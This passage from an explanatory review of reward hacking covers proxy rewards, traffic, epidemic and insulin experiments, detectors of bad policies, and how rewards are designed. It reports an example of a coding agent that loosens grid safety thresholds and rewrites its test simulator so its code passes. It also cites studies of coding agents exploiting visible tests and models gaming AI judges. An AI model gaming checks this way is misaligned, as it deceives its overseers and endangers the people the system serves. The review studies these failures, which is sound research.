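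Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential. An operator may also lack the information needed to use it. The occupancy measure is hard to estimate in a large system, and choosing a trustworthy θ requires some way of judging the true reward, such as expert assessment. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Rewards that no policy can hack

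Some designers might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard the controller optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when one exists. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The vehicle and people counts are hackable, because the last two rows of the table are such a pair.

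Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the controller may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one gives every policy the same score. This is because, unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in the shares raises one and lowers the other, and a policy inside the polytope can make that change. The result still holds when only near-optimal or almost deterministic policies are considered, because there is still room to move in every direction. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but it holds for any environment dynamics.

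However, a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the controller chooses from a finite list of policies and at least two of them behave differently. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms that its owner values equally. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A city choosing among a dozen fixed signal plans is in a similar position, although it would still have to find a suitable proxy. The guarantee does not cover a neural network that adjusts its action probabilities throughout training, because the network is not limited to a finite list of policies.

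Unhackability is too strict a test for practical rewards, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Suppose a reward gives waiting time a weight of 0.70 and the city would prefer 0.71. The two rewards are a hackable pair whenever the controller can trade waiting time against another term, even though the resulting loss would be tiny. Under the definition, a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward also counts against the proxy, although training on the proxy is unlikely to produce such a policy. A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking, since the learning algorithm might not find the policies that would cause it.

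### Correlation under existing behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and looking for a reward that matches the objective there. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But in a simulation with some automated cars, a policy trained on average speed made those cars block a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so the link between speed and commuting time had not been tested in that situation.

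The definition of reward hacking has two parts, both relative to a base policy, such as the present timetable or ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The first part excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second part sets the threshold at the base policy's true reward, because an operator who ends up below that level would have done better to change nothing.

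Suppose a base policy divides its time like this:

| Condition | Share of time | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor service | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good service | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Loophole | 1% | −5 | 2 |

The average true reward is 0.495 − 0.05 = 0.445, and the average proxy reward is 0.495 + 0.02 = 0.515. The covariance is 0.166 and the standard deviations are 0.740 and 0.519, so the correlation is 0.166/(0.740 × 0.519), or about 0.43. The proxy reward is therefore a legitimate proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But a policy that can stay in the loophole earns a proxy reward of 2, almost four times the base policy's, and a true reward of −5.

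The correlation depends on how often the base policy enters the loophole. If it never did, the correlation would be 1, but the loophole would be just as harmful if a controller found it. If the base policy spent slightly more than 3% of its time there, the correlation would be negative and an analyst would see that something was wrong. Operating records are therefore least likely to reveal faults that existing practice rarely or never triggers.

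Physical limits on the use of the loophole can change the result. Suppose the system can be in the loophole for at most a share *q* of the time, and the controller provides good service otherwise. The proxy reward is then 1 + *q* and the true reward is 1 − 6*q*. The controller still uses the loophole as much as it can, but its true reward falls below the base policy's only if *q* exceeds about 9%. At 5%, the true reward is 0.7, compared with 0.445 for the base policy and 1 for good service alone. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, although the operator loses 0.3 of true reward because of a fault in the proxy. When the existing service is worse, their definition excludes larger losses of this kind.

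The definition fits operations well in other respects, because a transport or power company nearly always has an existing system to serve as the base policy. It also doesn't require listing every possible policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that it matched intuitive cases of hacking in five test environments, and use it to justify a penalty for deviating from the base policy during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts the definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

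### Omitted aims that share a resource

The junction controller's reward counted the vehicles on both roads but not the people in them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simpler omission, in which the proxy leaves out whole attributes that the person giving the instructions cares about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes that all draw on a limited resource. More of any attribute is better, and each has a minimum. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, which would increase the proxy score.

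Their example is a service that recommends online content. It has four aims: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four values, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the service starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Optimising a proxy that contains only revenue and engagement first uses up what remains of the limit of 100, which can raise total utility to about 19.5. After that, the proxy can rise only at the expense of diversity and well-being. When it reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are both about 7.1, the other two are zero, and total utility is about 14.1.

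Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the total can fall below any given level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to treating this result as a general account of how proxies fail. The first is that the theorem applies only if some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. In Neth's example with two attributes, maximising only one leads to a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each. No further harm is possible because the neglected attribute cannot fall below its minimum. The second objection is that the theorem's main condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

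Both objections matter for operational controllers, which mostly have such limits. The assumption of a shared resource is realistic enough, since green time, buses, staff and electricity are all scarce, and a signal that gives more time to cars has less for pedestrians. If the reward leaves pedestrians out, as nearly all the rewards in Zhang and colleagues' review did, and no rule requires a crossing stage, the minimum service for pedestrians is none at all. A rule that lets people cross every two minutes sets a higher minimum, which the controller cannot go below. The model still predicts that pedestrians will get only that minimum, but their loss has a known limit.

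The assumption of a strict trade-off is less reliable, because it holds only when the system has no slack left, and many systems have plenty. In the model, every attribute uses up some of the resource and can change separately from the others. But in Crites and Barto's elevators, riding time fell along with waiting time.

### The catastrophe result

The most alarming of these results is about far more capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent whose reward depends only on outcomes, not on how it brings them about. The paper compares two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy that anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of perfectly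 maximising a reward that contains no information about the designer's wishes. An extremely capable robot with such a reward might rearrange the world in some arbitrary way. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two baselines.

They then prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe reward must contain:

information in bits ≥ D/p

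D increases with the gap between the safety threshold and the value of maximising an uninformed reward. The other quantity, *p*, is the highest average chance that a fully capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The formula includes *p* because identifying one good outcome is not enough if the agent probably can't reach it. The reward has to identify enough good outcomes that the agent can probably reach at least one.

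The lower limit depends heavily on *p*. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and, for an uninformed reward, the average resulting value plus half its standard deviation is about 0.01, so that D is 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, a safe reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. If *p* is one half, the lower limit is less than 5 bits.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the argument with a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Both changes raise the risk of a serious blackout. The designer could forbid either change after noticing it, but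 Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

A controller that can only set the output of generators has neither option. Several of the theorem's assumptions also fit it poorly:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its reward. A trained controller may come close in a simple task, but the waiting-time controllers in Manchester did not.
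- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about another. In operations, a queue of eleven cars is almost as bad as a queue of twelve. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, and *p* is then the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. For an outcome such as "short queues all day", that chance may be high.
- Uninformed behaviour is harmless. This is reasonable for a coding agent whose random changes nobody would accept. A generator with random settings could overload a line within minutes.
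- The designer fixes the reward in advance. Operators can revise theirs between rounds of training, although many studies keep one formula throughout.

When *p* is high, the theorem gives no reason to expect that a safe reward must be long. A short reward can still be unsafe, as in the junction example, which has three actions and a one-line reward.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help even when the reward contains very little information. Their result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that for any amount of information above zero, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than the uninformed baseline, as long as policies that look equally good at the outset are not always equally good in fact. This resembles the rise before the fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but the law cannot be used to work out how large the gain is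 or where to stop. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes the cautious alternative of imitating only the successful runs of an existing policy. Done exactly, this cannot lower the success rate, but if the designer defines success as a return above some threshold, the threshold becomes another proxy.

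## What happens in experiments where the true reward is known?

Researchers can measure the harm a proxy does by writing both the proxy and the true reward, training a controller on the proxy, and scoring it with the true reward. Pan and colleagues did this in 2022 with nine deliberately faulty proxies in four simulated tasks. Making the controllers' neural networks larger lowered the true reward for five of the proxies but not for the other four.

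### Four tasks and nine faulty rewards

In the traffic task, the controller sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. The road is either a motorway with an on-ramp or a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one. In the epidemic task, the controller raises, lowers or keeps the level of Covid restrictions each day in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the insulin task, the controller chooses a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is River Raid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

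| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell with larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
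| Epidemic | Penalty for illness too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They used size as a rough measure of a controller's capability, but acknowledged that larger networks do not always learn better.

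### The motorway merge

The clearest failure happened at the merge, when average speed replaced journey time as the reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one automated car is on the ramp.

If the ramp car merges, the others slow down to make room, and all 21 cars travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average over all 21 is (20 × 30 + 0)/21 = 28.6 metres per second. The controller is rewarded for average speed, so it gets a higher reward by stopping the ramp car, which never arrives.

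Merging is better when measured by journey time. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars travel at 27 metres per second and take 100 seconds each to cover a 2.7-kilometre stretch, or 2,100 seconds in total. If the ramp car stops, the other 20 take 90 seconds each, or 1,800 in total. After waiting five minutes, the ramp car has lost as much time as the others saved, and its loss grows for as long as it waits.

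The fault also depends on how busy the road is. With five cars on the motorway, stopping the ramp car gives an average of 5 × 30/6 = 25 metres per second, so the controller would let it merge. At these speeds, stopping the ramp car gives a higher average than letting it merge only when there are more than nine cars on the motorway. A trial late at night, when traffic is light, might therefore not reveal the fault.

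A reward can avoid this fault and still be based on speeds. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, give a formula for the traffic task whose main term is

1 − (root-mean-square gap between the cars' speeds and a target speed)/(target speed)

With a target of 30 metres per second, this term is 0.90 if the ramp car merges and 0.78 if it stops. Because the gap between each car's speed and the target is squared, one stationary car lowers the term more than 21 slightly slow cars do together.

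In Pan and colleagues' simulation, small networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the motorway while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp. At a certain network size, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, the physics term for sudden changes such as water freezing. The change may be abrupt partly because a car either joins the motorway or does not. It is less clear why the small networks did not learn something as simple as stopping.

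When the epidemic controller's proxy left out political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions much earlier than small ones. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so it scored better on the proxy. But it also meant imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which the true reward penalised heavily.

These jumps make small-scale tests a poor guide to how larger networks will behave. If a company tried several small networks and found that the true outcome held steady or improved, it could not safely assume that a larger network would continue the trend.

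### Longer training, finer control and better information

Pan and colleagues also tested three other ways of making a controller more capable, each in a single task.

One experiment varied how long agents trained on the video game River Raid. The true reward was for staying alive and moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell, as in the theoretical examples of Goodhart's law.

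In the traffic task, making the controls more precise by rounding each acceleration to a finer step left the proxy reward roughly the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, testing more of the population at random gave the controller better information. The proxy reward again showed no clear change, while the true reward tended to fall slightly.

The proxy reward did not rise in the precision and information results, so they are not quite reward hacking. If many policies earn about the same proxy reward, training does not favour the ones that also earn a high true reward. An operator who monitored only the proxy would have had no sign that service was getting worse.

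### What separated harmful proxies from harmless ones

The type of fault only roughly indicates whether a proxy will do harm. One of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the single proxy with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers chose the size of each fault, which matters because a small enough error in a weight will usually be harmless.

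The outcome seems to have depended more on whether the controller could raise the proxy at the expense of something that the proxy omitted or undervalued. At the merge, the controller could do this by sacrificing the ramp car. In River Raid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, which could have lowered the score, but they also steered better and survived longer. This raised both the proxy and the true reward, because the plane earns points for each checkpoint it passes.

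The proxies were not obviously unreasonable. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, before 1% of training was complete and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the controller hacked the reward. It was lower for the trained policies but still high. Pairs of rewards with a very high correlation showed no hacking, and the only pair with a negative correlation, speed and journey time at the merge, showed the most hacking.

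At the merge, the sign of the correlation between speed and short journeys depended on how the automated cars were controlled. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation when the cars imitated human drivers, while Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in runs of their learning controllers.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that, for a common family of learning algorithms, an error in the reward has a negligible effect if it concerns behaviour that still scores low on the proxy, or that the untrained policy is very unlikely to try. An error can even help. For instance, giving a mediocre option too low a score can keep learning from stalling there.

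"Harmless" in Pan and colleagues' study means only that the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. The proxy with too little weight on smooth movement is harmless by that measure, although longer training on such a proxy did lower the true reward. Some controllers trained on the proxy that discouraged shooting exploited a simulator bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran, so it survived without shooting or advancing.

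### Detecting bad policies by their distance from a trusted one

An operator usually can't calculate the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tested whether bad policies could be recognised without it. They assumed the operator has one trusted policy with acceptable but not outstanding results, and that a policy that acts very differently is suspect.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in the current situation. Pan and colleagues calculated the distance between the two sets of probabilities using two standard measures, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the sets are identical and grow as they diverge. They summarised each run by its mean distance or by its range, the largest distance minus the smallest.

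They scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

| Fault in the proxy | Policies (bad ones) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
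| Merge: speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge: speed replaces journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The detector that did best on the epidemic task did worst on the merge task in which speed was measured only near the ramp, so an operator would not know in advance which detector to trust.

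The percentages are also imprecise. With seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so reversing one pair changes the AUROC by almost five points. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out ambiguous cases, which probably made the task easier. The labels are not a fixed standard of harm either. The benchmark appears to include all four traffic proxies, even the one with too small a penalty for acceleration, which counted as harmless in the comparison of network sizes. Yet most policies in both tasks with wrong weights are labelled "problematic".

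A large distance from a trusted policy does not necessarily mean that a policy is bad, because a much better policy would also act differently. A bad policy may also differ only at a few decisive moments. The epidemic controller did its political damage on the days it tightened restrictions early, which may be why the range of distances worked so much better there than the mean. Small differences can also add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show two insulin policies that choose similar doses in any given situation, but one gives slightly less each time, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

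More recent detectors for language models do much better. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking, and the best three had an AUROC of about 0.96. The weakest reached 0.82 and raised false alarms in 35% of harmless cases at the common threshold. Some of the hacking in the benchmark exploits a judge's taste in style, which has no counterpart in a controller that outputs accelerations, so the result does not show that detectors would recognize a bad traffic policy equally well.

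### The true reward is a choice

In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues trained the controller to reduce a medical measure of health risk, then scored it by the expected cost of treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. Pan and colleagues count the risk measure as a harmful proxy from the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Their summary table makes this less clear by listing the objective as minimising health risk.

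Later papers swap the roles of the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues treat health as the true reward and cost as the faulty proxy, as does *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A controller that protects the patient's health at high cost therefore counts as a failure in the 2022 study but a success in the later ones.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use both versions as true rewards to test whether a method can recover whichever one a person prefers. The choice matters because, under their cost formula, a controller can save money by giving too little insulin, although the patient's glucose may stay dangerously high. The formula charges about 13 cents for each five-minute reading below 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre, so a year spent entirely below that level costs as much as ten emergency visits. High blood sugar costs nothing unless the patient dies.

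The same paper also uses average speed as a true reward for traffic and restrictions without political cost as a true reward for the epidemic, although both were faulty proxies in 2022.

The epidemic formula that includes political cost deserves a closer look, because the verdict on the early lockdowns depends on it. It subtracts 0.1 points for each day at the strictest level, and the same for each day with 1% of the population critically ill. It also subtracts up to 10 points for tightening the rules by one level when fewer than 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall:

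| Share infected, critical or dead | Penalty for tightening by one level | Equivalent days at the strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 |

This formula penalizes tightening the rules once before anyone is ill as much as 100 days of the strictest lockdown, in a simulation that lasts 192 days. Some governments might accept that weighting, but many epidemiologists would prefer the policy that acted early. The experiment shows that leaving out a term with such a large weight changes the policy a great deal, but not that the weight was right.

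### Does the effect of size hold up?

Work from 2025 and 2026 on the same tasks confirms that these proxies can do great harm. Laidlaw and colleagues started with a base policy for each task and trained it further. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. All the figures are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | After training on the proxy | After training on the true reward |
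|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Training on the true reward improved on the base policy in all three tasks. The learning algorithm could therefore find a good policy, and the damage in these tasks came from the choice of reward. At the Manchester junction, by contrast, a reward close to the operator's own metric gave poor results because the controller learned badly.

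But these results do not test the effect of network size. Laidlaw and colleagues used one size for each task, such as four layers of 512 units for traffic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on that work and mainly compares its own training method with Laidlaw and colleagues'. Pan and colleagues' trusted policy for the merge with speed as the proxy was a network with a single layer of four units. That tiny network merged, while a much larger one in a later study blocked the ramp. This is consistent with the 2022 finding, but the two studies differed in other ways too. The evidence for sudden changes at particular sizes still comes from the original experiments.

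There is slightly more evidence on training time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that longer training on its corrected rewards did no harm in the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually made the insulin policy worse.

Studies of language models suggest that size can have the opposite effect. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on tests they could use while working with their results on hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. More capable models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but even the best had one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found less hacking in larger models, though the lowest rate, from the largest model with an improved reward, was still 11.9%.

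*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes with a weak AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges rated the larger models' answers higher. But as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, and this share grew about as fast for large models as for small ones.

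These results are consistent with the 2022 study because increasing model size has different effects in the two settings. A large language model has already learned much about what people usually want from code, and *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gap partly to better inference about what the tests are for. A traffic controller trained from scratch has only its reward and observations. A larger network helps it raise that reward but gives it no information about what the operator intended.

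### Built-in faults and an imaginary operator

Pan and colleagues deliberately put faults into their rewards, so their count of five harmful proxies out of nine does not show how often real designers make such mistakes. Later researchers chose tasks where they expected hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings to make sure that it occurred without their remedy. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it cannot be used to estimate risk.

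The simulations also leave out people who would report problems. The simulated drivers follow a fixed formula for keeping their distance, and those stuck behind a stationary car on the ramp do not alert anyone. A real motorway agency would probably learn of the blocked ramp within minutes, but it might take much longer to notice that automated cars were changing lanes too often, which is another of the five harmful cases.

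No agency, health department or patient supplied the true rewards. For traffic, Pan and colleagues' true reward combines journey time with smooth acceleration, but a motorway operator might also care about noise, emergency access or equal treatment of the towns along the road. A policy with a high true reward could still disappoint that operator. Laidlaw and colleagues had a similar problem in a further experiment with a language model, where the true reward was a model trained on human preferences. They did not train a policy on it for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack the true reward too if optimised enough.

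## How are rewards designed in practice, and how can faults be found early?

Designers accidentally make mistakes similar to the faults that Pan and colleagues deliberately put into their rewards. Roy (2024) writes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers never have to design a reward, because they test their algorithms on benchmarks that come with one. In a real application, someone has to write the reward, and the project's success may depend on it. The best evidence on how people design rewards comes from self-driving cars and simulated robots.

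### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. The sample included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, and usually wrote to the researchers for missing details.

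They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | A higher score for behaviour that everyone agrees is worse | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
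| Risk tolerance | A willingness to accept too many crashes | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that the reward encourages | One clear case, not catastrophic |
| Missing aims | Outcomes that matter but have no term | No count |
| Redundant aims | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward made to improve a particular learner's results | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
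| Incomplete description | No published reward, discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers |

The second and third checks cover nine rewards because the tenth paper's simulated cars could not collide.

One of the seven rewards that failed the second check came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

The reward depends on changes in distance travelled along the route (in metres), speed (in kilometres per hour), collision damage (from 0 to 1), and the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane. A car that stays parked earns nothing. A car that accelerates to 60 kilometres an hour and completes a one-kilometre trip earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003 points. One that reaches the same speed but swerves into the opposite lane and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, minus a collision penalty of 0.00002,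 which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Crashing still lowers the controller's score, because it ends the trip and loses the remaining 502 points. The fault matters when the controller cannot drive safely. A car that crashes halfway through every trip scores 501 points each time, so it scores higher than a car that never leaves its parking space.

The third check is to calculate how often a car can crash before staying parked scores higher than driving. One of the two rewards that passed the second check subtracts points for time, acceleration and collisions, and subtracts more for faster collisions. On a 40-metre trip, arriving scores −31, staying parked until time runs out scores −120, and crashing halfway scores −2,342. (Knox and colleagues' appendix gives −516 for the crash, but that leaves out the car's speed and does not fit the rest of their calculation.) Compared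 with parking, arriving gains 89 points and crashing loses 2,222. Driving therefore scores higher if the car completes more than 25 trips per crash, which is about one kilometre of driving.

The CARLA reward was the most cautious of the nine. Yet Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States travels about 2,000 times as far between crashes as this reward requires. To require even that driver's level of safety, the reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points.

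Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low, because a controller that crashes constantly at the start of training may learn from a large penalty that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Their figures also depend on assumed trip lengths and leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would not help the CARLA reward, because the car earns points for progress before the crash. One of the other failing rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

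### Terms that describe good driving

Of the 13 papers that used shaping, many rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits are not always right. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the loophole listed in the table, a racing controller kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so missed the best line through the bends.

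Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward separately from any shaping terms and reporting a policy's total for each. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping separated the two, and only three reported the total reward. If a paper reports only collisions, a reader can't tell whether they came from poor learning or from a reward that made collisions worthwhile.

A reward term that measures an outcome can also be faulty. Suppose the reward is the share of the route that a car completes. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before departure. Most commuters would much prefer the second. A bus reward that counts passenger-kilometres has the same fault, since carrying everyone halfway scores as much as carrying half of them all the way.

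Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Governments already price small risks of death. For 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death on a trip would cost $11.60. Passengers' fear when a driver brakes late is much harder to price.

### Designing by trial and error

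All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues started with a weighted sum as the reward, trained a controller, looked at its behaviour and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet balanced their elevator reward by hand, which suggests that the practice extends beyond driving.

Designers often start from a reward that is accurate but hard to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 1 point for success and 0 for anything else. A controller may go through thousands of trials without earning that point, so designers substitute a reward that gives more frequent feedback. If they tune the substitute while watching one learning algorithm, they may end up compensating for that algorithm's weaknesses instead of describing the task.

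Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. In computer experiments, they confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, such as how fast it learns. They then watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions and found similar evidence. A company that switched to a better algorithm might therefore get worse results from the same reward. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the one used to tune the reward has an advantage.

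The experts worked on a small puzzle called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. Even with only four weights to set, the experts found it hard to write a good reward.

The typical mistake was to judge each situation separately. Scores that look sensible for single moments can add up to a total that rewards the wrong task. For example, an elevator designer might subtract a point for each second a passenger waits and add a point for each second a passenger rides, because riding is better than waiting. A passenger who waits 20 seconds and rides for 30 earns the controller 10 points. If the elevator carries the same passenger up and down for five minutes, the controller earns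 280. Subtracting two points for each second of waiting and one for each second of riding keeps the preference for riding but removes the reason to prolong the trip.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping terms this way if they keep them separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward when they learn from a controller's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted, but only to reflect the new understanding.

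### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to test a reward before training anything on it. A person who knows the task compares pairs of behaviours and states which of each pair is better. The designer then calculates the total reward for each behaviour and checks whether it puts the pairs in the same order. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which uses a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

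σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a bus operator ranks four evenings of service from A (best) to D (worst). The reward subtracts one point for each second that headways deviate from their target.

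| Evening | Headway error (s) | Holding (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: even service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: slightly uneven service | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| C: even service, with a full bus held for 5 minutes | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| D: bunched buses | 600 | 0 | −600 |

The four evenings make six pairs. The reward ranks four of these pairs in the same order as the operator, reverses B and C, and scores A and C as equal. The coefficient is therefore (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. Both problem pairs involve the held bus, which points to the missing term.

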